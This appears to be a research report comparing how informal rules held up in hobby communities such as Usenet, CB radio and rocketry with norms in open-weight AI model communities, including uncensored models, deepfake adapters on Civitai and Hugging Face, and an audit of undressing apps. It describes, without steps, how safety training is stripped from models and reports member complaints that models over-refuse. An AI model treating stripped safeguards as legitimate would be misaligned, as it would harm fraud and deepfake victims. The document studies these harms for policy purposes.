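Usenet and NoSleep shared most of the features that people blame for the erosion of informal rules. Both lacked an exam or a law to back their customs, let users hide behind account names, and took in huge numbers of beginners within weeks. NoSleep nevertheless seems to have kept its rule that readers must treat every story as true, which suggests that these conditions are not enough to erode a custom.

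The clearest difference between NoSleep and Usenet is that NoSleep's moderators could remove any post from the only place where it appeared, while Usenet's volunteers needed thousands of server owners to cooperate. Advertisers therefore had a reliable audience on Usenet even when nearly every reader hated them. In this comparison, commercial abuse looks like a result of weak control as well as a cause of decline.

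NoSleep and Usenet differed greatly in control, but the evidence for NoSleep's success comes from only twelve interviews. NoSleep also had one narrow purpose that newcomers could understand quickly, while Usenet carried thousands of newsgroups with separate customs. The figures on Reddit removals suggest that control also takes more work in larger groups.

### What Ostrom's principles explain

Ostrom looked for rules that successful fisheries, forests and irrigation systems had in common, but the rules varied too much from place to place. In 1990 she instead proposed eight broader "design principles" describing how communities make and enforce rules for a shared resource. For example, the users take part in changing the rules, and penalties start small and grow with repeated offences.

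*A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) tested these principles on 77 cases from the research literature. It split three of them in two, making eleven conditions. A case supported a condition if the community met it and succeeded, or lacked it and failed. The table covers six of the conditions and gives the number of supporting cases per exception for each. Its last two columns apply the conditions to the two radio services.

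| Condition | Supporting cases per exception | Ham radio | CB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitors are users, or answer to them | 11.7 | Volunteer hams | FCC engineers |
| Benefits match what each user puts in | 10.0 | Harder exams bring more frequencies | Same rights for everyone |
| Clear line between users and outsiders | 5.3 | Exam and licence | Many users unlicensed |
| Users help change the rules | 2.8 | Hams agree on band plans | FCC wrote the rules, after about 600 comments |
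| Penalties start small and grow | 2.3 | Notice, then referral, then loss of licence | Warnings and small fines, rarely more |
| Government lets users make their own rules | 2.2 | Yes, within limits | Hardly |

Ham radio meets these conditions much better than CB does, and the gap is widest in monitoring, the condition with the strongest evidence. Who employs the monitors may also matter, as two forests in Nepal illustrate. In one, households paid for two guards and supervised them. In the other, the local authority paid the guards, villagers had no say over their work, and people were taking too much timber by the end of the study.

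An experiment in ten Colombian villages supports the same conclusion. Villagers played a game about harvesting from a shared forest. In five villages, players could talk to each other before choosing how much to take. In the other five, they heard that a new regulation limited each player to the amount that was best for the group, with a one-in-sixteen chance of inspection. The players under the regulation took more than those who had talked. CB's rules also came from outside, and the chance of a fine was small.

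The evidence for Ostrom's principles has limits. Cox and colleagues relied on the judgements of researchers who usually knew whether a community had succeeded, and only nine failed cases had enough detail to test the condition about who the monitors answer to. They also describe critics who found the principles too rigid, including one who argued that villages in Zimbabwe with strong social ties preferred negotiation to penalties. Enforcement can also be a response to trouble. One study of 95 Indian forests found worse conditions where villagers had hired a guard, probably because they hired guards when a forest was already in decline. Similarly, a large number of Usenet cancellations reflects the amount of spam as much as the quality of enforcement.

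Rocketry fits the principles badly. Most flyers have no part in writing the code, nobody monitors them, and they face no series of penalties for breaking it. The principles describe resources that one person's use takes away from others, as a transmission does on a crowded radio band. A launch in one park takes nothing from a flyer in another. But all flyers share the hobby's reputation among parents, insurers and regulators, which a few bad accidents could spoil for everyone.

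### A code without penalties

The American chemical industry tried to protect its reputation with a code called Responsible Care. Favourable public opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and the Bhopal disaster, in which a leak at a Union Carbide plant in India killed thousands, had harmed uninvolved companies too. The industry's main association adopted the code in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. The code set out more than 100 management practices but no pollution targets. Companies graded their own progress, and the association had expelled nobody for falling short.

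In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox tested two predictions about such a code. Supporters expected shame, shared values and practical advice to improve members' conduct. Sceptics expected companies to join for the reputation and then make little effort. King and Lenox used federal reports of toxic releases from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996, weighting each chemical by toxicity. They estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, and measured how far each plant was above or below that level.

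Members were dirtier than comparable companies and improved no faster. In the simpler analyses they improved more slowly, but this gap was not significant once the researchers controlled for fixed differences between companies. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully report progress while lagging behind its rivals.

Most of the weak performers already belonged to the association when it required all its members to adopt the code. King and Lenox found no sign that dirty companies rushed to join after 1990, so their study does not show that the code attracted bad companies. They also warned that members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look worse.

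Later research on accidents is more favourable to the code. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership cut accidents by 69%, or about three a year per hundred plants. A different method gave a much smaller reduction, about two-thirds of an accident per hundred plants. The larger estimate assumes that government pressure over pollution made companies more likely to join but did not otherwise affect accidents. That is debatable, since a company under scrutiny might become more careful about everything.

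The same pair examined pollution at 3,278 plants in Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* An earlier version found that members did not reduce their pollution relative to similar plants. The accident and pollution results may be compatible, because an explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while much of the harm from pollution falls on other people. A code without penalties may work better when the person who breaks it is also likely to suffer. This would help explain why rocket flyers seldom misuse motors, which can burn their own hands, and why drone flyers need more supervision.

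King and Lenox contrast the chemical companies with the operators of American nuclear power stations, whose industry body inspected its members and twice passed its findings to the federal regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. The nuclear industry also had fewer companies, and they competed less. Like the nuclear body, the ham league's Volunteer Monitors can refer cases to a federal regulator, the FCC. King later argued, in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that effective programmes need outside pressure and impartial checks. Responsible Care moved in that direction in 2005 by making independent certification compulsory, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*.

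Hobbyists who share a reputation with outsiders can also be penalized for what the outsiders do. The model aircraft clubs lost their exemption after people outside the clubs bought drones. Hams faced a similar problem in the 1970s, when the FCC restricted amplifier sales to reduce interference from CB, and the ham league challenged the agency in court. A group that fears losing its privileges has a reason to police its members, but it cannot police people who never joined.

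### Rules that lasted without a gatekeeper

CB is hard to reconcile with the view that rules need someone who controls what newcomers want. Its users developed what AP called "its own special language and its own subculture", and these customs spread to millions of people without an exam, a club or a penalty. The slang is easy to explain, because a newcomer who uses different words is harder to understand. The truck drivers' habit of passing on news about fuel and police is harder to explain, since a driver could listen and never contribute. But sharing news took almost no effort, and a few talkative drivers could inform many silent ones.

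Shasta County is the strongest counterexample, because its rules could be burdensome to follow. Ranchers put up with damage to their land, and the custom survived a large influx of newcomers without any gatekeeper. The best reply is that neighbours who expect to deal with each other for years each control something the others will eventually need, and few hobbyists depend on each other that much. Still, the case shows that lasting ties can sustain informal rules without a gatekeeper, and it would count against any claim that a large influx must overwhelm such rules.

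### Few cases, and all of them famous

The comparison has too few cases to isolate a cause. Seven features, each present or absent, can combine in 128 ways, and six cases cover at most six of them. Several features also occur together. Ham radio has an exam, call signs, clubs and a regulator, so its record cannot show which of these a new hobby could do without.

The cases are also mostly American, and people remember them because they grew spectacularly or quarrelled in public. Few historians would study a hobby that absorbed its newcomers quietly or one that fell apart while it was small. The outcomes are hard to compare because the records differ. The FCC sampled conduct on CB once, the rocketry associations count injuries and failed flights, and much of the Usenet record is what people wrote when they were annoyed.

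### Is erosion mostly nostalgia?

Nostalgia is a plausible explanation for some of the supposed decline. Usenet veterans could not agree on when the decline happened, and they blamed AOL's subscribers for trouble that had started earlier. In ten Reddit groups that suddenly grew, the share of comments complaining about quality fell slightly. CB radio had no golden age to decline from, because its users ignored the rules almost from the start.

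Official figures can also make behaviour seem to be getting worse. GAO reported that CB violations increased after the FCC adopted stricter rules in 1965. Some of that increase may have occurred because the new rules classed more ordinary conversations as violations.

Nostalgia cannot explain Usenet's spam, since administrators could count the messages they had to cancel. It also cannot explain the early fall in Wikipedia's share of well-meaning newcomers, because the people who judged the newcomers' edits did not know when the edits were made. It best explains why Usenet's old members blamed newcomers as a group, even though most of the lasting damage came from a few advertisers.

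## What rules do open-weight model communities have, and how well are they kept?

Open-weight model communities have many rules, but people seem to follow them mainly when a website won't work otherwise or when doing so attracts users. Publishers often neglect rules that take effort and bring them little, such as describing a model's limits. Many members also value free access to models they can change, which conflicts with several of the rules. Most of the evidence is counts of what publishers fill in, and few counts go back far enough to show whether conduct changed as the communities grew.

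### From the laboratory to the laptop

A company such as Meta, Google, Mistral or Alibaba usually trains the original model and publishes its weights. Most of these models have had safety training, which teaches them to refuse some requests. Other people then fine-tune the model, merge it with another by blending their parameters, or compress it by storing each parameter less precisely so that the file fits on a home computer. They publish the result on a hub, usually Hugging Face, where others can modify it further. Ollama, a program for running models at home, has its own catalogue. People compare models and swap advice on forums such as r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit group about running models on one's own computer.

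The AI security company 10a Labs traced this chain in *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) by searching Hugging Face for uncensored models published between January 2024 and early March 2026. It found 3,471 originals and 8,164 compressed copies, about 2.4 for each original. At least 1,055 accounts made uncensored models, but only 24% of them also repackaged any. Three accounts produced 52% of the compressed copies, and the busiest of these takes requests from the public. Other people made about 1,800 copies from one maker's 192 originals, so the models no longer depend on the account that first published them.

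Until late 2025, uncensoring a model took some knowledge of how models work internally. A free tool then reduced the job to one command, much as the self-levelling drone let beginners fly without lessons. New uncensored originals rose from about 89 a month to about 338. But easy installation seems to matter more to users than the number of models. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended uncensored models. Developers had begun publishing more of these before the tool appeared, at about the time Ollama's catalogue matured. Ollama appears in the instructions of 43% of the applications, and direct downloads from Hugging Face in 14%.

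### Eighteen million users and a new owner

In August 2023, Hugging Face hosted over 300,000 model repositories, the folders in which people publish their models (Gorwa and Veale, 2023, *Moderating Model Marketplaces*). Three years later it had more than 3 million models and 18 million users, according to Nvidia's chief executive (Huang, 2026, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*). That is more users than Citizens Band radio had licences at the height of its craze, and the number may grow much further. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, is aiming for 100 million "AI builders" in the next few years (Nusca, 2026, *It's official*).

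Huang announced in his post that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. The deal was expected to close in the first half of 2027 (Tech.eu, *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face*, 2026), and that was still the plan on 4 December (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal*, 2026). The US Justice Department is asking whether the purchase would let Nvidia control a key distribution point for AI, according to Stan (*DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, 2026).

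The sale could affect the community's rules because Hugging Face's staff enforce many of them. Huang promised that the site would stay open to every model builder and every kind of chip, and listed safety among the things Nvidia could help improve. Taha (2026) reports in *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face in $12.93 billion deal* that Delangue intends to keep running a neutral platform. But Nusca explains that Nvidia sees open-weight models as a core source of future revenue, because its biggest customers are designing their own chips. A company that earns more as more people run models has some reason to keep the rules light, as CB manufacturers did. Nvidia also has a reason to want stricter rules, since a scandal on the site would now damage its reputation too.

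### Seven norms

The table lists the main norms. Only gated downloads rely on software that can stop someone before they break the rule.

| Norm | What it asks | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | Describe the model's origin, uses and limits | Mostly nobody, though users complain about missing instructions |
| Credit to the parent model | Name the model it was built from | Users who want to know what they are downloading |
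| Use-restricted licence | Keep the model away from listed uses | The licence's owner and, occasionally, the hub's staff |
| Adult-content tag | Warn visitors about sexual or disturbing material | The uploader and the hub's staff |
| Gated download | Give contact details and accept terms first | The publisher, through the hub's software |
| Honest benchmark claims | Publish test scores that others can reproduce | Users who run the tests again |
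| Unrestricted access | Share models that anyone can run and change | Members' approval and criticism |

Members disagree about what unrestricted access requires. In *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) analysed 134 heavily discussed posts from r/LocalLLaMA, written between March 2023 and January 2025. Some members call a model open source only if its makers also publish the data and code needed to rebuild it. Others strictly apply the definitions in existing software licences. Pragmatists welcome any release they can use. Members preferred open models for reasons including privacy, reliability, the chance to experiment, and escape from what they saw as censorship by AI companies. Half of the commenters in the sample commented only once, so these may be mainly the values of frequent commenters.

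### Cards, credit and licences

*Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, November 2026) provides the best evidence on compliance. It covers Hugging Face's public repositories created up to 2 September 2026. Of the 3.03 million model repositories, 66.4% had a card. The figure was 99.5% for Spaces, the demonstration apps that people host on the site, because an app won't run without a card.

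The share of models with cards was probably lower in the past. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Liang and colleagues that found fewer than half of models had one. If so, compliance rose as the site grew. But the 2026 count includes any card file, even an empty one, and some training software creates the file automatically.

The older studies also found that publishers rarely filled in the section of the card on limitations. In a separate sample of 100 cards, the cards usually gave technical details but omitted most of the information on safety. Of the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86% had documentation, compared with 7.9% of those that nobody had downloaded. Publishers who want users have a reason to explain their work, and good documentation probably attracts users.

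The custom of crediting the parent model seems fairly well kept, though the evidence is indirect. 10a Labs could work out where the parent model came from for all but about 4% of the uncensored models it studied. Even people who remove a company's safeguards usually leave its model recognisable, perhaps because users look for familiar names and need to know which software will run the file. A recognisable name is not necessarily proper credit, and 10a Labs did not check whether publishers had followed the parent's licence.

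Licensing practice is worse. A 2025 study by Stalnaker and colleagues found that only 37.8% of models and 27.6% of datasets on Hugging Face declared a machine-readable licence. A 2023 audit by Longpre and colleagues found that more than 70% of the datasets it covered on Hugging Face and GitHub lacked a licence. Anyone who builds on a model with no declared licence may not know which uses its original makers prohibited.

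Use-restricted licences nevertheless became popular quickly. Gorwa and Veale report that the share of Hugging Face models under OpenRAIL, a family of these licences, rose from 0.54% in late September 2022 to 9.81% four months later. OpenRAIL forbids uses such as predicting who will commit crimes or making undeclared realistic images of people. The figures measure how often publishers attached the licences, but nobody can see what most users do with a model on their own computers.

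Hugging Face's staff do sometimes enforce a licence. In 2023 they removed a model that apparently made an imitation of Xi Jinping, China's leader, sing. They cited the licence of the voice software behind it, which prohibited political activities. Hugging Face redacted parts of the complaint before publishing it, so it is unclear who sent it. GitHub had received a Chinese request about similar voice models in 2021, but seems to have left many of them online. One danger of enforcing every licence is that the developer of one component can end up deciding whether people may share political satire.

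### Gates, tags and benchmark scores

Some publishers make people apply before they can download a model. In *When Models Meet Users*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) labelled 662 discussion threads about 38 popular models on Hugging Face, and 85 of them were about permission to download. Most of these concerned Meta's Llama models, which have a custom licence and require approval. One applicant had been refused without explanation and suspected it was because he had listed himself as an independent researcher. Another was still waiting after three days.

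The gates do little to control what people do with a model once they have access. Gorwa and Veale noted that Hugging Face did not check the contact details people gave, and suggested that such a gate might be "friction theatre". One approved user can also publish a modified copy that has no gate. Llama is the parent of about half of the uncensored models that 10a Labs traced to Western companies, or roughly three in ten overall. This partly reflects Llama's popularity, and there might have been more uncensored versions without the gate. Even so, Meta's approval process inconvenienced many people with ordinary reasons for wanting Llama and failed to keep uncensored versions off Hugging Face.

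Tagging is also inconsistent. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face, a total that probably includes repackaged copies. Only 16.5% had the "Not-For-All-Audience" tag. The researchers saw this as weak moderation, but a model that refuses fewer requests isn't necessarily meant for sexual material, so the figure doesn't show how many models needed the tag.

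Members sometimes check benchmark scores, the test results that publishers use to advertise their models. Liu and colleagues found seven threads in which users had tried to reproduce a published score, and report that this was often difficult. Different settings could explain the difficulty as easily as dishonesty. Seven threads are too few to estimate how many publishers exaggerate, but they show that users test each other's claims without being told to.

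### Ten complaints from one user

The European Union's AI Act gave the community new outside rules. Its duties for makers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine violators since August 2026. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues searched about 4.2 million repository cards for models, datasets and apps, and found that 1,394 (0.033%) mentioned the Act. Of these, 1,129 had short statements about compliance or who was responsible for it. Publishers often passed the responsibility to users or to the makers of the parent model, and seldom explained how they had complied.

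Many of the 99.967% of publishers who did not name the Act may have had no duties under it, and others may have complied anyway, so the low number does not show how many broke the law. A few misunderstood the Act. One owner argued that his model was exempt because it had used too little computing power, but the threshold he cited comes from non-binding guidelines, not the Act.

The same study looked for peer oversight in the discussion pages attached to each repository. Out of more than a million discussions, 41 mentioned the Act, and 15 of those included a claim that someone had broken it. One user opened ten of the 15. In three of these ten, other people reported the user as spam, and in two the repository's owners hid the discussion. Four of the remaining five concerned licences or copyright.

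As far as the evidence goes, very few people make formal complaints, and those complaints are not welcome. Members may complain about bad conduct more often in discussions that don't mention the AI Act. Ham radio also has few volunteer monitors, but the league and the FCC back them. A stranger who posts ten warnings about the AI Act has no such backing, so a repository owner can't easily tell whether they are a careful monitor or a nuisance.

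### Are uncensored models a breach?

Many members consider uncensoring legitimate because they think the person who runs a model should decide what it does. They object to companies' refusals as censorship, and some refusals do block fairly harmless requests. A few of the complaints that Liu and colleagues read were about models declining only mildly sensitive material.

People also want such models for practical reasons. Of the GitHub applications that 10a Labs found, 37% were general chatbots, 16% were cybersecurity tools and another 16% processed documents. Security specialists test systems by attacking them, so a model that refuses to discuss attacks is of little use to them. They also have a tradition of publishing code that exploits a flaw once the flaw has been fixed, and many were angry when GitHub removed such code in 2021.

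Opponents argue that the tools also make fraud and hacking easier, and that the victims have no say in what hobbyists publish. 10a Labs classified 411 of the 1,643 applications (25%) as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. The 25% is a rough figure because the malicious category includes anything designed to exploit the lack of safeguards. It also covers only published tools, so it excludes those that criminals kept private and may include some that never hurt anyone.

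Another objection is that a release is permanent. A company can withdraw or repair a closed model but cannot recall copies of an open one from people's computers. Some hobbyists also worry about their reputation. In 2023, a user on a forum for image models complained that sexual content on Civitai made AI in general look bad, much as hams worried about what the FCC would think of unruly operators.

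Uncensoring is also done commercially. Venice.ai, a company that sells access to AI models, paid the maker of a popular family of uncensored models to make one for it. The same volunteers who copy hobbyists' work then made 73 repackaged copies of the model, giving the company free distribution.

In Bicchieri's terms, publishing an uncensored model probably doesn't break a social norm on a forum like r/LocalLLaMA, because many members neither expect each other to leave a company's refusals in place nor think that they should. The growing number of uncensored models is therefore poor evidence that the community's norms are eroding. Like the FCC's ban on chatting over CB radio, the refusals came from outside and interfered with something many people had joined to do. But CB chatter mostly bothered other CB users, who could at least complain on the air, while someone defrauded with the help of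 an uncensored model is unlikely to be on the forum to complain.

### Why a model is harder to judge than a post

A moderator can read a whole post before deciding whether to remove it. Gorwa and Veale explain that a hub's staff can't do the same with a model, partly because nobody can list everything it contains. A model may have memorised parts of its training data. Earlier research found that GPT-J, an open language model, had memorised at least 1% of its data. A model can also combine facts from different sources into something new, such as a profile of a private person. The hub often cannot see the training data, and reading it would not reveal every combination.

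The other reason is that a model is a tool whose effects depend on who uses it and how. Gorwa and Veale describe three things moderators could consider, each resembling a legal standard.

| What moderators consider | Legal counterpart | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| What the uploader intended | Intent | Easiest to check, from the title and card, but an uploader can hide the purpose |
| How people have misused it | Knowledge | Takes monitoring of what happens outside the site |
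| How people could misuse it | Strict liability | Takes expert judgement, and could cover almost any general-purpose model |

GPT-4chan, a model from 2022, shows how a model's purpose, record and possible uses can support different decisions about it. Yannic Kilcher, a Swiss machine learning researcher, fine-tuned GPT-J on more than 130 million posts from a section of 4chan known for hate speech. He called it a prank, and used the model to post more than 30,000 messages there. Then he uploaded it to Hugging Face. Prominent researchers condemned him, but one anonymous user replied that "a model is a tool", and the model could have had some value for research on detecting hate speech.

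Hugging Face had no content policy that covered the case. Delangue at first offered to leave the model online if Kilcher added warnings and switched off the features that made it easy to try. Staff later blocked access completely. The company published a fuller policy that August. It revised the policy in June 2023 so that staff would consider where a model came from, how its developers had handled it and how people had used it.

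Gorwa and Veale were writing in November 2023, and the hubs have changed since. Hubs were then reluctant to remove any model that might have a good use, and preferred to make such models harder to find or try, for example by requiring a login or disabling the demo. More precise measures required judgement, which was expensive, and some hubs had very few people to exercise it. Civitai hosted tens of thousands of image-generation models, including many of real people, and reportedly had fewer than ten employees.

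## What happened when model-sharing sites banned harmful models?

The best-documented ban came in May 2025, when Civitai, the main site for sharing image models, prohibited models that imitate real people after pressure from the companies that process its payments. The ban removed tens of thousands of models, but by July members had put more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face under names that hid their purpose. The ban probably made such models harder to find, but nobody seems to have measured whether people made fewer abusive images as a result.

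People use these models to make deepfakes, realistic AI-made imitations of an identifiable person. Many are non-consensual intimate imagery, meaning sexual images made or shared without the consent of the person shown. The victims, like those of fraud, rarely belong to the community that shares the models.

### A tag for celebrities

Civitai opened in November 2022, and the first model with its "Celebrity" tag appeared the same month. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted 34,439 models with that tag by the end of 2024. People had downloaded them 14.9 million times, an average of about 430 times per model, and uploaders were adding almost 2,400 models a month.

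Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, reached a similar total using different labels. They collected data on 231,252 models and 40.6 million images from Civitai and found 33,804 adapters with a "person of interest" flag, 15% of all the adapters on the site. The close match suggests that both counts are roughly right.

Nearly all of these models imitate women. Of the 100 most downloaded, 97 imitated women, one a man and two mixed groups. Most of the subjects worked in film, television or music, and 14 were adult performers. But the tag also covered people few would call celebrities, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

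Making such a model had become easy. Guides on Civitai and elsewhere explained how to train an adapter on a powerful home computer in about fifteen minutes, using some 20 photographs. In August 2024 Black Forest Labs released Flux, an open image model that produced better pictures and was cheap to adapt. Uploads of celebrity models jumped that month. By December, 44% of the popular Flux adapters that Hawkins and colleagues examined on Civitai imitated real people.

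A fairly small group uploaded most of the models. The 34,439 models came from 2,804 accounts, half of which had uploaded only one. The other half averaged about 23 each, and one account had uploaded 975. Users could tip the makers, but tips totaled only about $1,500, or one cent for every hundred downloads. Most makers presumably wanted something else, such as an audience or the models themselves.

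Sexual and other adult content also took up a growing share of Civitai. Wagner and Cetinic found that the share of images the site rated as unsuitable for a general audience rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. In an earlier study, Palmini and colleagues measured a rise from 56% to 73% between October 2023 and April 2024. Wei and colleagues (2024) found that such images attracted more reactions from other users than tamer ones, which gave uploaders who wanted attention a reason to post more of them.

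These figures are weak evidence that members were breaking more rules, because Civitai allowed sexual images of fictional people. Revealing clothing or violence is also enough for an image to get the rating, and automated classifiers wrongly flag pictures of women more often than pictures of men. The figures show a change in what people used the site for, which is closer to a changed norm than to disobedience.

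### Decent sample pictures

Before the ban, Civitai prohibited showing real people in any "mature or suggestive context", and anyone could ask the site to remove a model of themselves. But the prohibition applied only to pictures on the site, such as the samples on a model's page, and not to what people made with the model after downloading it. An uploader could comply by choosing tame sample pictures, and Hawkins and colleagues found that many did so while hinting at the model's real purpose in the tags or description. Others disguised the person's name by swapping letters for digits, which suggests they expected moderators to object.

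Hugging Face had a stricter written policy, which prohibited content published "without the explicit consent of the people represented". It also had far fewer deepfake models at the time. The table covers popular models from the Stable Diffusion and Flux families, which Hawkins and colleagues checked by hand.

| | Hugging Face | Civitai |
|---|---|---|
| Models checked | 5,158 | 10,191 |
| Models that imitate a real person | 197 (3.8%) | 1,884 (18.5%) |

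The stricter policy may explain part of the gap. But Civitai also specialised in images and had a tag for browsing celebrities, and the researchers had to define "popular" differently for each site. Hugging Face still hosted almost 200 models that seemed to break its policy, probably because its staff mostly waited for complaints.

Civitai enforced its ban on photorealistic depictions of children much better. Hawkins and colleagues found no models designed to produce them, and the site reported that it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models for child sexual abuse material. But Wagner and Cetinic found that, among popular models that included a record of their training captions, about 5.6% had tags that usually mark sexualised drawings of children. Such tags don't prove what a model produces, but they show that moderators who looked only at names and sample pictures could miss a good deal.

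The contrast between the two rules suggests that Civitai could control uploads when it decided to. Its tolerance of models of real adults was therefore at least partly a choice.

### The payment processors' ban

404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that early in May 2025, Civitai indicated that pressure from payment processors was forcing it to change its content rules. Members began to organise an archive on Discord, a chat service. Later that month Civitai announced that it would no longer host models of real people, and gave uploaders a short time before it removed the existing ones. The archivists then worked faster, downloading models from Civitai and uploading them to Hugging Face, and someone wrote software to do this in batches. Hundreds of people were still in the Discord channel in July.

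Civitai appears to have enforced the ban thoroughly. It deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, according to data that Wagner and Cetinic gave 404 Media. If uploads had continued at the rate of late 2024, the site would have had about 46,000 models tagged as celebrities by May, so the deletions probably included untagged models too.

The payment processors could force this change because Civitai needed them to collect its customers' money. They were in a similar position to the rocketry associations and the administrators behind the Usenet Death Penalty. The models had stayed up for two and a half years under a written rule, but came down within weeks of the processors' objection. President Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which covers sexual deepfakes, on 19 May, and this may have added to the pressure.

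The ban did not persuade members that the models were wrong. The archivists saw hundreds of others working to keep the models available, so they had more reason to expect thanks than disapproval.

### Five thousand models called "LORA"

On Hugging Face, the models had generic names such as "LORA" or "Test model", so nobody could tell from a model's page whom it imitated or find it by searching for a celebrity's name. The archivists therefore built a separate website as an index. Visitors could look up a model by its old name, its old address on Civitai, or its hash (a code computed from a file's contents, which is the same for identical files). The index showed sample pictures and a link to the copy on Hugging Face.

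A reporter checked the list of deleted models against the index and found more than 5,000 that had been saved this way, at most a tenth of what Civitai removed. The number that survived is at least that high, because archivists were still uploading and some people must have kept private copies. The archivists may have saved the most popular models first, in which case a tenth of the models could meet far more than a tenth of the demand.

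The ban still had some effect. Before it, anyone could browse a celebrity category on a large public site. Afterwards, people had to know that the index existed. That may have put off people who were merely curious, but it was a small obstacle for determined users. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, said its reporter had no trouble finding the models.

The move to Hugging Face was easier to see than the company's response. Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions. A week later, Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported that the models were still available, including one that sexualised a teenage-looking likeness of an actress. That model had been there for almost five months, since before Civitai's ban, so not all of the problem came from Civitai's former users. A spokeswoman said that the company was always working to identify content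 that broke its guidelines, and asked people to report it. After the reporter sent a list of links, the company removed some of the models but did not ban the accounts that had uploaded them.

Only a few accounts appear to have uploaded much of the archive, so banning them would have taken little work. Hugging Face could also have compared new files with the hashes of the deleted models, as the archivists' own index did. This would have caught exact copies, though uploaders could have evaded it by altering a file slightly.

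One difficulty was that people disagreed about what Hugging Face's policy prohibited. Hawkins and colleagues thought that any model of a real person made without consent probably broke it. 404 Media read it as banning sexual content made without consent, but not models merely capable of producing it. The company's own practice did not settle the question. When it removed models that imitated Xi Jinping singing, a co-founder cited its rule against impersonation without consent, yet 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* found that the company kept similar models of President Biden.

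Hugging Face's enforcement has remained uneven in other areas. In November 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that the company had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks while many others stayed up.

### Why developers felt unable to control later use

Some of the archivists' reasoning was familiar from older open-source projects. Before Civitai existed, Widder, Nafus and colleagues interviewed contributors to an open-source program for making deepfake videos, and reported the results in *Limits and Possibilities for "Ethical AI" in Open Source* (2022). The contributors appealed to Freedom 0, the free-software principle that anyone may run a program for any purpose, which a licence forbidding pornography would have broken. They also tended to see the technology as neutral and to think that others would build it anyway if they stopped.

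Widder and colleagues distinguished harm that comes from how people build a program from harm that comes from how others use it. Open-source communities are good at correcting the first kind because anyone can read the code and point out a fault. But reading the code doesn't reveal who is using it to humiliate a classmate, so contributors could have had strong norms about honest, careful work and still had no way to stop abuse.

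The argument that others would build the tools anyway is stronger for deepfake software than for an adapter that depicts one particular person. Many people were developing the software, so one developer quitting would have changed little. But an adapter of a woman with a few thousand followers may exist only because one person decided to make it. The argument that the tools are neutral is also weaker for such an adapter, because it has far fewer uses than a general image generator.

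### One photograph and a browser

Using an adapter takes some skill, but by 2026 Hugging Face also offered an easier route through its Spaces apps, which run in a browser. Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026), in *Unmoderated by Design*, audited these apps for AI Forensics, a European non-profit, running three tests in the summer of 2026.

| Test | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | An AI model read the code of nearly 500 popular apps that produce images or video | 3% checked the output for explicit content; none checked requests or uploaded pictures |
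| Capability | Researchers asked the models behind nine leading image editors to undress a person in an AI-made picture | Seven complied |
| Demand | Researchers ran their own image-editing apps for a week and recorded what people asked for | 73% of 1,081 requests were sexual |

The researchers' own apps were decoys that always returned an error message instead of an image. Of the sexual requests, 83%, or about three-fifths of all requests, were attempts to undress or otherwise sexualise someone in the uploaded picture. In 95% of those cases the person was a woman. About 6.7% of the sexual requests, or roughly 50, involved a minor.

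Only 3.6% of the requests involved someone recognisable. The targets on Civitai were different, probably because of the technology. Training an adapter takes about 20 photographs, which are easy to collect for an actress, while an editing app needs only one, which almost anyone may have of a colleague or neighbour. The researchers could not tell how many of the pictures showed real people and how many were AI-made.

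The audit used one AI model to judge the code and another to sort the requests. Both could have made mistakes, although the researchers checked a sample of the sorting by hand. The code review would also have missed any safeguard inside the underlying model, and the audit did not cover private apps or those that require approval.

The 73% figure needs the most care, because it describes a week's traffic at a few apps and can't be applied to Hugging Face's users as a whole. Bouchaud and Semenzin regard it as a minimum, because they did not advertise their apps as sexual. But Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, points out that mainstream tools such as Gemini and ChatGPT refuse these requests. People who want to remove a background can use those tools, while people whose requests are refused have to look elsewhere, so the apps on Hugging Face may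 attract an unusually large share of them. The researchers also recorded no account details, to protect privacy, so many differently worded requests could have come from one frustrated person.

Even a much lower share would be a problem that the community's norms could not address. Visitors to an app don't have to join a forum, read a model card or talk to anyone, much as a drone buyer could fly without meeting a club member. Nobody else sees their requests, so nobody can object. Some of the site's more active users also encouraged the practice. Bouchaud and Semenzin found posts on Hugging Face that compared undressing services by quality and cost.

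### A gap in the safeguards

Hugging Face told WIRED that there was a "gap" in some image-editing tool developers' use of safeguards and that it was working on the problem. It also said that filtering requests or scanning images across the whole platform was not technically possible. Senator Maggie Hassan cited both statements in a letter to the company dated 30 July 2026, which the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress published. She asked what the company had tried, how many apps it had removed, and how a victim could report an app, and requested answers by 20 August.

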